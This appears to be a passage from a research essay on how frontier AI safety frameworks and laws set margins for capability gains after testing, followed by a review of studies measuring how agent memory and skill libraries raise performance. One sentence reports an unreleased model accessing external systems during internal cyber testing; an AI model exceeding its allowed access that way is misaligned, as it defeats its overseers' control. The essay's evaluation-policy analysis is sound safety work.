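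METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey. It predates METR's review of Anthropic's July models. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who each saw a 1% chance. Five respondents first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic had meant it.

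METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%. It especially doubted that employees could judge the most that elicitation might get out of a model they had barely used. Allowing for later gains requires this kind of judgement. The question also left each employee to decide whether several months of accumulated notes would count as a modest improvement in tooling. It covered only three months, half the longest gap that the current policy allows between reports.

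METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a whole field of research. Agents can accumulate notes and tools over months of real use, so the evidence from public use is directly relevant to later gains. But a company can collect that evidence only after release, which is too late if the model turns out to be dangerous or its weights are public.

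### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The company tests with the best scaffolds available and treats the result as a lower bound, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It commits to accounting for this uncertainty and to reassessing its evaluations when techniques change. This follows the advice of Davidson and colleagues but leaves out the buffer they recommended. Without a buffer, a decision-maker who is told that a result of 45% is a lower bound doesn't know whether to plan for 50% or 70%.

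In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, while publishing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet Californian and European rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight. This narrower internal coverage matters for gains from memory because an agent that staff have used for months may have a fuller memory store than any outside customer's.

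By August the framework was out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. *Managing frontier AI risk* later set out the company's new procedures, which include safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The second review is a natural time to assess what memory adds, because employees will have worked with the model by then and evaluators could test it with the notes and tools it has built up instead of guessing their effect.

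Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework builds the margin into its tests. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and sets an alert threshold below each one. A model should therefore trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer, which must be large enough that a model doesn't cross it before the next round of tests.

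The first version, in May 2024, set a target of a new round of tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The second, in February 2025, dropped both figures. It gave no size for the buffer but allowed the company to move the alert threshold, or test more often, if progress made the buffer inadequate. It also called for testing the model with scaffolding, to reflect the systems people were likely to build with it.

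A company commits to an alert threshold before it knows whether the model will pass, so it can't shrink the margin to fit the score. This is an advantage over a margin that an assessor adds afterwards. But whether the margin covers gains from memory depends on how the company chose the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level. If it considered only how fast new models improve, a frozen model with a growing memory store could cross the critical level without anyone testing it again.

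### The European code

Developers can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they meet obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its part on catastrophic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. The drafters assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign the code must define tiers of risk and decide whether the risk from each model is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires them to include a safety margin in that decision. The margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for under-elicitation, which together make up the elicitation gap. No company policy discussed above names both as clearly. But the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or what unit to measure it in.

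Measure 7.2 requires the company to explain its margin. Suppose a model scores 45% on a test and the next tier begins at 60%. The company could report a margin of 15 points and list everything the margin is meant to cover, but a regulator would still have to ask how many of those points were for later gains. If the evaluators think they may have missed 12 points of capability during testing, only 3 are left for what the agent learns afterwards.

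The explanation goes to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect it. So a developer may have given regulators a figure that the public can't see. The figure may also be missing from the developer's published safety policy. Anthropic, for example, uses separate documents to deal with legal requirements that go beyond its own policy.

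### Does the "expected use context" include memory?

Appendix 3.2 of the code requires evaluators to match both the elicitation that relevant misuse actors could achieve and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. If that context includes an agent with a memory store, then on a natural reading the test should include one.

The recitals, which guide interpretation, support this. The chapter regulates models rather than the systems built from them, but signatories recognise that assessments should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture and other software into which the model may be integrated. Memory stores are software of this kind, and companies already sell them. Under the European Commission's drafting, every measure should also be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

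It's less clear that the test has to include the contents of the memory store. An evaluator could give the agent a working but empty store and claim, with some justification, to have matched the context expected on the first day of use, but by the hundredth day the store will contain notes the agent has written. The developer can't know what those notes will be for each customer, and a test that supplied notes on its own tasks would overstate what most agents can do.

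The rule on misuse actors requires more, because someone planning a cyberattack over several months can keep records of what failed, save working code and return to both. An evaluator who gives the model one afternoon and no saved files hasn't elicited as much from the model as that person could. For threats like this, the test should let the model practice on related tasks before scoring begins.

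The margin under Measure 4.1 then has to cover whatever the test leaves out. Under this reading, a developer can account for more of the gain in the test or more of it in the margin, but it can't leave memory out of both. The reading is plausible but not settled, because neither the appendix nor the recital names persistent memory.

The code also requires lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. Companies can define these by time, training compute, user access or affordances (what a system allows a model to do). Adding persistent memory to a product gives an existing model a new affordance, so it could be a trigger. The slow growth of the stored memory afterwards would be covered only if the company had also set a trigger based on time.

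### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law sets a margin for later gains.

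Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason not to commit to a numerical margin. Anthropic publicly admitted in 2024 that one set of its tests hadn't been designed to establish its sixfold buffer. A similar shortfall could now lead to a fine, but if a company had promised only "appropriate headroom", a violation would be much harder to prove. A law that required every developer to state a numerical margin, but let each choose its size, would remove this reason to be vague.

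### How the company frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the written commitments of twelve companies. Most of the team work at SaferAI, the organisation behind the forecast by Lifland and colleagues. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on every criterion, and gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement with each of the 780 scores.

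Stelling and colleagues score companies partly on how they factor post-training enhancements into their capability assessments. This criterion falls under risk treatment, which also covers safeguards and monitoring, and the median company scored 21% on that part of the scheme. Safety margins fall under risk analysis and evaluation, because Stelling and colleagues hold that thresholds should include them in case dangerous capabilities arise unexpectedly. The median score for that part was 17%.

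| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practice of all twelve companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% on risk analysis, the lowest of the four categories. So a developer can't fix its thresholds and margins just by copying its competitors, though it could largely fix its governance that way.

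The scores were low for several reasons. Companies often define thresholds with words such as "severe" that nobody can measure, and use phrases such as "as appropriate" that leave major decisions to their discretion. Some had also weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. An assessor can't work out how large an allowance should be without knowing what chance of error the company will accept.

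These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it promises. They also depend on the graders' judgement and on a demanding comparison with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Anthropic's score predates its 2026 rewrite, which removed some of the specific rules.

Stelling and colleagues also point out that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model's own capabilities stay the same. This applies to a frozen model with a growing memory store, so a company has to keep checking its safeguards after release even if its original measurement of the model was correct.

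### Whether dangerous capability tests keep memory

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) assesses Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. The chemical and biological tests included expert red teaming, in which specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They generally used an earlier snapshot that was trained without the usual safeguards and had extended thinking, web search and research tools. The card's account of these tests doesn't mention notes or skills that the model carried over between sessions.

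In another exercise, five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of the nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. The exercise was much closer to real work than a set of short questions, but 16 hours is short compared with the months a determined group could spend building up a memory store.

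Anthropic doesn't need an allowance for later gains at the lower of its two biological thresholds, because it already treats the model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and applies the matching safeguards. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, for which the company regards anything above 0.80 as notable.

An allowance for later gains could matter at the higher threshold, which concerns models that can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 does not reach it. Biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2 out of 4 for the help it provided, and no expert has yet given any model the top rating. They found mistakes of scale, made-up yield and dose figures, and overconfident plans that the model revised only when challenged. It also produced few new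 ideas and kept returning to the same design.

Memory would probably help with some of these weaknesses more than others. An agent that has been corrected on a dose calculation can write down the right method and check its next plan against it. Notes seem less likely to give original ideas to a model that rarely has any. An assessor could ask which weaknesses would be removed by corrections from past work, and whether the rest are enough to keep the model below the threshold. The card doesn't break the weaknesses down this way.

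For automated research, Anthropic relied partly on internal observations. It saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and it judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. The pace of progress can reflect gains from memory without a special test, as long as staff use agents that save their notes.

The card mentions a "wider safety margin" for cybersecurity, but this margin is in the safeguards. The filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This gives some protection against later gains, because a filter can block a request whether or not the agent has a good memory store. But it doesn't measure how much more capable the agent might become, and it gives no protection once someone has stolen the weights.

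The table compares the margins in these documents, including two of Anthropic's that are no longer in force.

| Source | Stated margin for later gains | Unit | Are memory, skill libraries or self-edited scaffolds named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2024 | Sixfold buffer | Effective compute | No |
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 | Headroom of no stated size; full tests after a fourfold rise or six months | Effective compute; calendar time | No, only scaffolding in general |
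| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | None | None | No |
| Anthropic's staff survey, February 2026 | Three months of modest improvements | Calendar time | No, only scaffolding and tooling in general |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | None; test results count as a lower bound | None | No, only scaffolds in general |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Buffer of no stated size below each critical level | None | No, only scaffolding in general |
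| EU code of practice | Required, but the company chooses the size | The company chooses | No, only system architecture and integrated software |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | None | No |

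## Gains from memory of past tasks

None of the margins in the table above is based on a published measurement of how much an agent gains by keeping notes. Researchers made many such measurements in 2026, and the results vary widely. One strong model lost eight percentage points when it received notes from related work, while another nearly doubled its success rate by its fourth attempt at the same tasks. Most of the variation seems to come from the tasks and the feedback, so an average of all the results would be accurate for very few real agents.

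### From an attempt to a lesson

An agent that learns from past tasks follows the same loop as the bank agent that Tablan and colleagues built. It attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a lesson and retrieves that lesson in a later task. The feedback may be another model's assessment of the attempt, a pass or fail, or the correct solution. Nothing in this loop tests whether a lesson is true, so a wrong one stays in memory and can affect every later task in which the agent retrieves it.

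In August 2026, Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce published *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, a careful re-evaluation of two well-known versions of the loop. Salesforce has a practical interest in whether such agents are reliable enough for businesses.

In Agent Workflow Memory (2024), a model writes down a workflow after a successful task, with two to five steps that would work for similar tasks, such as opening a project's page, clicking on its commits and then on its contributors. All the stored workflows go into the prompt for every later task. ReasoningBank (2025) stores more general advice, up to three items per task, and learns from failures as well as successes. It retrieves only the items that look most relevant to the new task.

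Both methods originally showed clear gains on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web browsing tasks that involve shopping, maps, a forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. Agent Workflow Memory raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 32.7% to 36.3%. ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 of the tasks. Each result came from a single pass through the tasks in a fixed order. Taken at face value, the results would lead an assessor to allow four to seven percentage points for memory.

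### The Salesforce re-evaluation

Ye and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, in a better scaffold, and ran each configuration three times. They added VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks that require the agent to understand images, and 267 tasks in customer-management software from a second benchmark, SCUBA. They also gave the memory-writing model better feedback by telling it whether each attempt had actually succeeded. Earlier experiments had relied on another model's judgement, which Ye and colleagues found unreliable.

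The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved. Ye and colleagues report no-memory results only for the default order.

| Benchmark and task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, first shuffle | – | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, second shuffle | – | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
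| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | – | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | – | 52.9 | 56.4 |
| SCUBA, default | 29.7 | 28.0 | 31.1 |

On WebArena in the default order, Agent Workflow Memory lost 0.7 points and ReasoningBank gained 1.5. The p-value for the gain was 0.23, meaning that if memory had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 23% of experiments. Ye and colleagues then ran ReasoningBank and the no-memory agent three more times. Over all six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07, so the gain may well be real, but it is small.

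They suggest that memory helps less because agents now perform better without it. GPT-5-mini without memory did slightly better than the original ReasoningBank agent did with it. But that can't be the whole explanation. When they tested ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the original 7.2-point gain, the score rose only from 49.0% to 51.0%, even though the starting score was just 2.3 points higher than in the original experiment. The set of tasks and the scaffold also differed, and the original result may have come from a lucky run.

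Shuffling the tasks hurt performance more. Averaged over the two shuffled orders, the agent with ReasoningBank had a WebArena success rate 4.5 points lower than the agent with no memory. The no-memory baseline used the default order, so the comparison is fair as long as earlier tasks don't change the websites in ways that make later ones harder. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better with shuffled tasks than with the default order, while Agent Workflow Memory did worse.

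Memory also made results less predictable. Across 12 groups of tasks from the three benchmarks, results varied more between runs with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons, one for each group and memory method. On the GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Early luck compounds because a lesson from one task changes how the agent attempts the next. The pattern was weaker with two other models, but an allowance for later gains still has to cover an unusually good run as well as an average one.

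### Why the lessons failed

Ye and colleagues found that the default order tends to put easier tasks first. In two of the three task sequences they plotted, the no-memory agent passed about 75% of the first tasks but fewer than 40% after task 150. An agent with memory could therefore collect notes on tasks it could mostly do and use them on harder ones. Shuffling the tasks removes this advantage, since many of the early notes then come from tasks that are too hard for the agent.

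Ordinary users don't sort their requests by difficulty, so the shuffled results are probably a better guide to everyday use. But someone trying to get the most out of an agent can start it on easy tasks and delete its bad notes, so the shuffled results should give little reassurance to an assessor concerned about deliberate misuse.

The other cause they propose is underspecification. The model that wrote the lessons often lacked information about what the agent could do or what the task was. The agents had only a web browser, but the model kept recommending programming interfaces they couldn't use. In another task, a user asked a shopping site for something to relieve tooth grinding. The right answer was a mouth guard, but the agent gave medical advice and then made a note to gather more details about the patient next time.

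An agent could also carry a bad habit from one task to later ones. When a map site failed to load a route, one agent calculated the straight-line distance from the coordinates and guessed the driving time. This sometimes gave the right answer, so the agent saved the trick. The earlier in a run it saved the trick, the more often it later used it instead of the site's route planner. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called self-reinforcing error, in which an agent acts on a stored conclusion, never tries the alternatives, and so never finds out that the conclusion was wrong.

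Ye and colleagues tried to fix the lessons by giving the model that writes memories the grading criteria, the websites' error messages and clearer instructions. With all three, ReasoningBank recovered 2.9 points on the first shuffled order and 1.1 on the second, about 31% of the loss. The agent still did worse than it had without memory, and the rest of the loss remains unexplained.

### Large gains when tasks repeat

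The July 2026 experiment by Tablan and colleagues found much larger gains. Their bank agent went through the full set of 97 customer-service tasks four times. Even without memory, it could search about 700 policy documents, so the gains were in addition to what it could look up.

Without memory, Mistral Large, a model with public weights, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. When it learned only whether each attempt had passed, the rate was 10.3%, 1.6 times the baseline. When it also received a correction after each failure, the rate was 17.0%, 2.6 times the baseline. Corrections raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, from 24.8% to 39.7%. The study did not test Sonnet 5 with pass-or-fail feedback alone.

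These averages understate how good the agents became, because they include the first attempts, when there were no notes on those tasks. With corrections, Sonnet 5 solved 26 of the 97 tasks (27%) on the first attempt and 48 (49%) on the fourth. Mistral Large went from 9 to 23. The fourth attempt is more useful for setting an allowance, because the danger depends on what the agent can do once it has learned. Pass^4, which counts only tasks solved on all four attempts, would show no gain for Mistral Large. It was 3.1% in every condition, because it excludes any task the agent fails once and then learns.

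The main reason for caution about these results is that each correction contained the solution to a task the agent would soon face again. Tablan and colleagues consider the objection that the memory simply stores answers. They reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, that the agent has to recognise when a rule applies, and that a different model could also use the notes. These points are reasonable, and they show that the agent did more than repeat stored answers. But the customer's underlying problem and the correct actions were the same on every attempt.

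In the experiment, lessons from one task also did little to help with others. By the time the agent first attempted the last few tasks, its store held lessons from most of the others. Yet success on first attempts was about the same with memory as without it, and nearly all of the measured gain came from seeing the same task again. Tablan and colleagues think lessons helped so little with other tasks because each task in the benchmark depends on its own decisive rule.

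The pass-or-fail condition is a cleaner test of learning from experience, because the agent never sees a solution. The gain in this condition was 3.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 7.2. The agent solved 16 of the tasks at least once, compared with 13 without memory and 32 with corrections.

The authors sell Spark, the memory system they tested, and ran each condition only once. They released their data and test code, so others can check the result. Large gains from memory need checking. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) describes an apparent gain of 37 points that shrank to one point when the same code read the answers in both conditions. In another check, all 100 questions in a repeated run already had a stored record, so the system could retrieve its own earlier answers.

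### Coding agents gain little

Software repair seems like a good setting for memory, because an agent can work on the same project repeatedly. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) tested three memory systems, one of them in two versions, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs in 12 Python projects. They presented each project's tasks in historical order and ran everything four times.

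The model fixed 73.0% of the bugs without memory and between 72.7% and 73.4% with it. The most favourable confidence interval reached only 1.5 points above the baseline, so this is a fairly precise null result.

Xu and colleagues then used another model to trace what happened to individual notes. Most of the notes that reached the agent were irrelevant to its task, and it ignored more than half of the relevant ones. Of the 714 notes it did act on, 421 helped, 16 did harm, and the rest made no difference or had unclear effects. But helpful notes turned up in only about 4% to 7% of runs. So memory had little effect mainly because useful notes rarely reached the agent and affected its work, not because bad advice cancelled out good advice. A better memory system might do more with the same experience, so an assessor shouldn't treat these results as an upper limit on the gains from memory.

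*VibeMemBench* (2026) used only coding tasks for which a note from earlier work in the same project had improved the results of one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. When five other models received the same notes, one didn't gain at all and the other four gained between 1.1 and 4.5 points. All five confidence intervals included zero, though the highest upper bound was about 9.5 points. Results were worse when memory systems had to find useful notes themselves. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system, the agent did no better than without memory.

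This benchmark favours memory, because every task has at least one note known to have helped another model. A gain of under five points in such conditions suggests that missing notes aren't the main obstacle to fixing bugs. The agent can read the code, run it and work out much of what a note would contain.

### What makes a gain large

Memory adds most when an agent lacks information that it can't work out for itself. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested an extreme case, using tasks that an agent could hardly complete without having done an earlier one. Across six models, agents succeeded in 3% to 10% of the tasks without that experience and 97% to 100% with it in the conversation. Notes in a file and saved scripts also made the tasks possible. The gain was smaller when the experience was out of date, and success then fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

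Information can also be valuable because it takes a lot of work to find again. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined agents doing AI research and development. In one case, an agent with memory reused a training recipe it had already tuned and got the best result on its first try, while an agent without memory repeated the search and settled on a worse recipe. Memory did harm when it kept an agent on a mediocre approach that the agent would have abandoned if it had started fresh.

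The gain also depends on the quality of the feedback. In the bank experiment, corrections added nearly three times as many points as verdicts, which told the agent only whether it had passed or failed. But the agent retained what it learned from corrections less reliably. After passing a task, it passed again on the next attempt 65% of the time with corrections, compared with 88% with verdicts alone. Someone who can supply expert corrections should therefore expect a larger but less dependable gain than someone who can only tell the agent that it failed.

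Gains from feedback can be mistaken for gains from memory. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 17 combinations of model and scaffold on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels. When the agents received feedback after a failure and could submit once more, the share of levels they passed rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Part of that gain must come from having another try with a hint. The agents kept their notes with or without feedback, so the 5.3 points can't be used as an estimate of what memory adds.

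Tasks don't have to repeat exactly for memory to help, but they need something in common that the agent can learn. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, designed six sequences of tasks with a hidden pattern. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names and inconsistent price formats. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries for each new question. To compare sequences with different scoring systems, they divided the gain by the room for improvement:

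Normalised gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

If an agent scores 40% without memory and has a normalised gain of 25%, memory closes a quarter of the 60-point gap to 100% and raises its score to 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest normalised gain in the study, at 25.4%, compared with 19.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

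The gains behind these averages varied widely between tasks. Sonnet 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained 23.9% on average, but 65.1% on forecasting sales and 43.6% on the database. The top-ranked system learned almost nothing useful about a codebase, a poker opponent or a series of disease studies. An allowance based on the average would be much too small for an agent doing work like the sales or database tasks, and larger than necessary for one doing work like the other three.

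The best result came from leaving the whole history in the model's prompt. No dedicated memory system clearly beat this method with the same model, and several did much worse. *Memory Tax* (2026) similarly found that, with a small model on tool-use tasks, several methods did worse than copying the most similar past attempts into the prompt. On web tasks, condensed lessons could do better. An evaluator can therefore measure much of the gain without a sophisticated memory system, at least over a few dozen tasks, though months of history would be too long for most prompts.

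The effect of model strength is less straightforward. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models a short summary of a related past repair before each of 99 bug-fixing tasks. The summary gave the earlier bug's location and cause, and described how an agent had fixed it and checked the fix.

| Model | Solved without memory | Solved with the summary | Change in points |
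|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 24.2% | +4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2% | 27.3% | +4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.3% | 32.3% | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.5% | 39.4% | −8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 50.5% | −2.0 |

The three weaker models gained and the two stronger ones lost. Chen and colleagues think the summary gives a weaker model a useful starting point but distracts a stronger one that would have found the bug by itself. Even with the right past repair chosen for it, Opus 4.8 still lost about five points. But the table shows only one run for each model, and the largest loss amounts to eight tasks. When Chen and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 three times, its average gain was only 2.0 points.

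The bank experiment suggests that memory does not necessarily matter less as models improve. Memory lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score by two points when it fixed bugs but raised it by 15 when it served bank customers. Its gain at the bank was larger in points than that of Mistral Large, a far weaker model, though smaller as a multiple of the starting score. The most likely explanation is that a stronger model can work out more from the code in front of it, but can't deduce how a particular bank wants a case handled. An assessor should therefore ask what a capable model would still have to learn on the job, rather than assume that its general ability makes memory unnecessary.

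## Gains from skill libraries, including those written by stronger models

A skill is a procedure that an agent can carry out step by step, often with code to run, whereas a lesson in a memory store is advice that the agent still has to work out how to act on. Skills are easier to check than lessons, because someone can try one on old tasks and then keep, revise or delete it. They are also easier to pass on, since an agent can run a script without any of the experience that went into writing it.

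The idea goes back to Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent that looked up its saved code when it had a similar goal. Newer systems also keep written procedures. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Minecraft agent that stores its procedures separately from its record of events, so it can correct a procedure without changing the record.

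A skill today is usually a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts and reference documents. The agent opens the folder when a task seems to match the skill's description. Several companies share the format, so a skill made for one model will usually load in another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million skills in public collections, compared with 37,000 in a snapshot from January 2026. The count includes duplicates, but an agent doesn't have to write its own skills.

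Saved code also tends to keep running when reused. In *SkillCraft* (2026), skills that agents saved at one level of difficulty typically ran without error 97% to 100% of the time at another. But code can run without error and still get the task wrong, as the contacts script did when it stopped at 130 records.

### How GRASP accepts or rejects a skill

The most careful test of a skill library comes from Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*. Their main benchmark, MedAgentBench, asks an agent to look up patients and place orders in a simulated health-record system. The library starts empty, and the same model does the tasks and writes the skills:

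1. The agent attempts a batch of 48 practice tasks.
2. The model sorts the failures by cause, such as leaving out a date filter.
3. It proposes up to four edits to the library. Each one adds, changes or removes a skill.
4. The system takes up to 36 earlier practice tasks, half of them past failures and half past successes, and reruns them with the current library and with each edited version.
5. It keeps the best edit that meets two conditions, or none if no edit does.

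The conditions are:

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

F is the number of past failures that the agent now passes, and R is the number of past successes that it now fails. F₀ and R₀ are the same counts for the current library. Suppose F₀ is 3 and R₀ is 1. An edit that brings F to 9 and R to 2 gains five tasks on net, but the system rejects it because R rises by one. An edit that brings F to 6 and leaves R at 1 gains only three tasks, but the system can accept it.

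With this procedure, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b went from 40.6% to 88.8% on new tasks of the eight types it had practised. On two types it had never practised, it went from 8.7% to 56.3%. Four other models gained 17 to 40 points on the practised types and 24 to 79 points on the others. The finished libraries contained about five skills on average.

The gains depended heavily on the test. When the system applied one proposed edit per batch without testing it, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.1%, about the same as with no skills at all. With four untested edits per batch, it scored 63.5%. When Moll and colleagues added the test to five other methods of learning from experience, all five improved by 1.6 to 15 points on the practised task types, but none improved on the unpractised ones. They think the test works best on a small library whose contents the system can change and remove.

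A 48-point gain is far larger than any margin discussed so far, but an assessor shouldn't simply add it to a test score. The skills that Moll and colleagues print are mostly about how the software works. One is a reminder to convert a patient's record number into the system's internal identifier before using it in a request. The benchmark requires exact matches, so a model that gets such a detail wrong can fail a whole class of tasks. Many of these failures would count as spurious under METR's guidelines, and a careful evaluator would fix them during the test. Much of GRASP's gain is therefore capability that a good test would already have measured.

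Results elsewhere were more modest. On a redesigned version of the benchmark, gpt-oss-120b gained 16 points on practised task types, while GPT-5.4 gained three and GPT-4.1 gained nothing. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 failed mostly because they used up their eight permitted actions paging through search results, and no skill fixed this. Outside medicine, gpt-oss-120b gained 28 points on simulated household tasks, 21 on a shopping site and 5 on database questions. It gained only 0.9 on operating-system tasks, which can be done in many ways and have fewer recurring patterns. These tasks look the most like the command-line work in a hacking test, so the small gain is mildly reassuring, though the test set had only 35 tasks.

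### Curated skills against model-written ones

SkillsBench compares agents with and without curated skills. Contributors took these skills from public collections or from their own professional experience. The skills had to help with a whole class of problems and could not contain the answer to the test task. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, three times each.

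Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science, 18.9 in cybersecurity and 11.6 in software engineering, although the cybersecurity figure is based on seven tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training data. The maintainers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which inflates these gains.

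They also had three leading agents write their own skills. A fresh session of the same agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The experiment is a poor test of whether models can write useful skills. The instructions told the writing agent not to solve the task, so it had no practice to draw on. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues audited, the second session never opened the skills. When an agent did use one, an untested mistake could ruin its answer. One skill stated the wrong unit for a 3D scan as fact, and the agent's answer was off by a factor of a thousand. On an earlier version of the benchmark, self-written skills lowered scores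 by an average of just 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), but *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the tasks have changed since then, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The comparison also isn't strictly between people and models, because Li and colleagues certify that people wrote the task instructions, but not that people wrote all the curated skills.

Models do much better when they write skills after practising and keep only those that help. In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had five models attempt tasks with known answers, record what went wrong, and propose skills, which the system kept only if they raised the score on separate tasks. Averaged over five benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 49.5% to 68.1%. Three Qwen models gained 12.3, 17.5 and 23.9 points, with larger models gaining more. Gemini's gain was about 37% of the possible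 improvement, compared with 25.5% for curated skills on SkillsBench. The tasks differ, and the *WikiSkill* models practised on the same benchmarks that later tested them, so the comparison doesn't show that model-written skills are better. But an assessor can't assume that useful skills have to be written by humans.

Ordinary users may see smaller gains than these. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit of curated skills shrank when agents had to pick them out from irrelevant ones or search a collection of 34,000 skills. Someone preparing an agent for a particular job can choose the skills by hand and avoid most of this loss.

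### Skills that a model could not have written

The most important finding for setting an allowance is that a frozen model can use skills it could not have written itself. Moll and colleagues gave the library that GPT-5.4 had built, unchanged, to two generally weaker models.

| Model doing the tasks | Task types | No skills | Its own library | GPT-5.4's library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Practised | 40.6% | 88.8% | 76.0% |
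| gpt-oss-120b | Unpractised | 8.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Practised | 54.2% | 71.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Unpractised | 18.1% | 41.7% | 71.1% |

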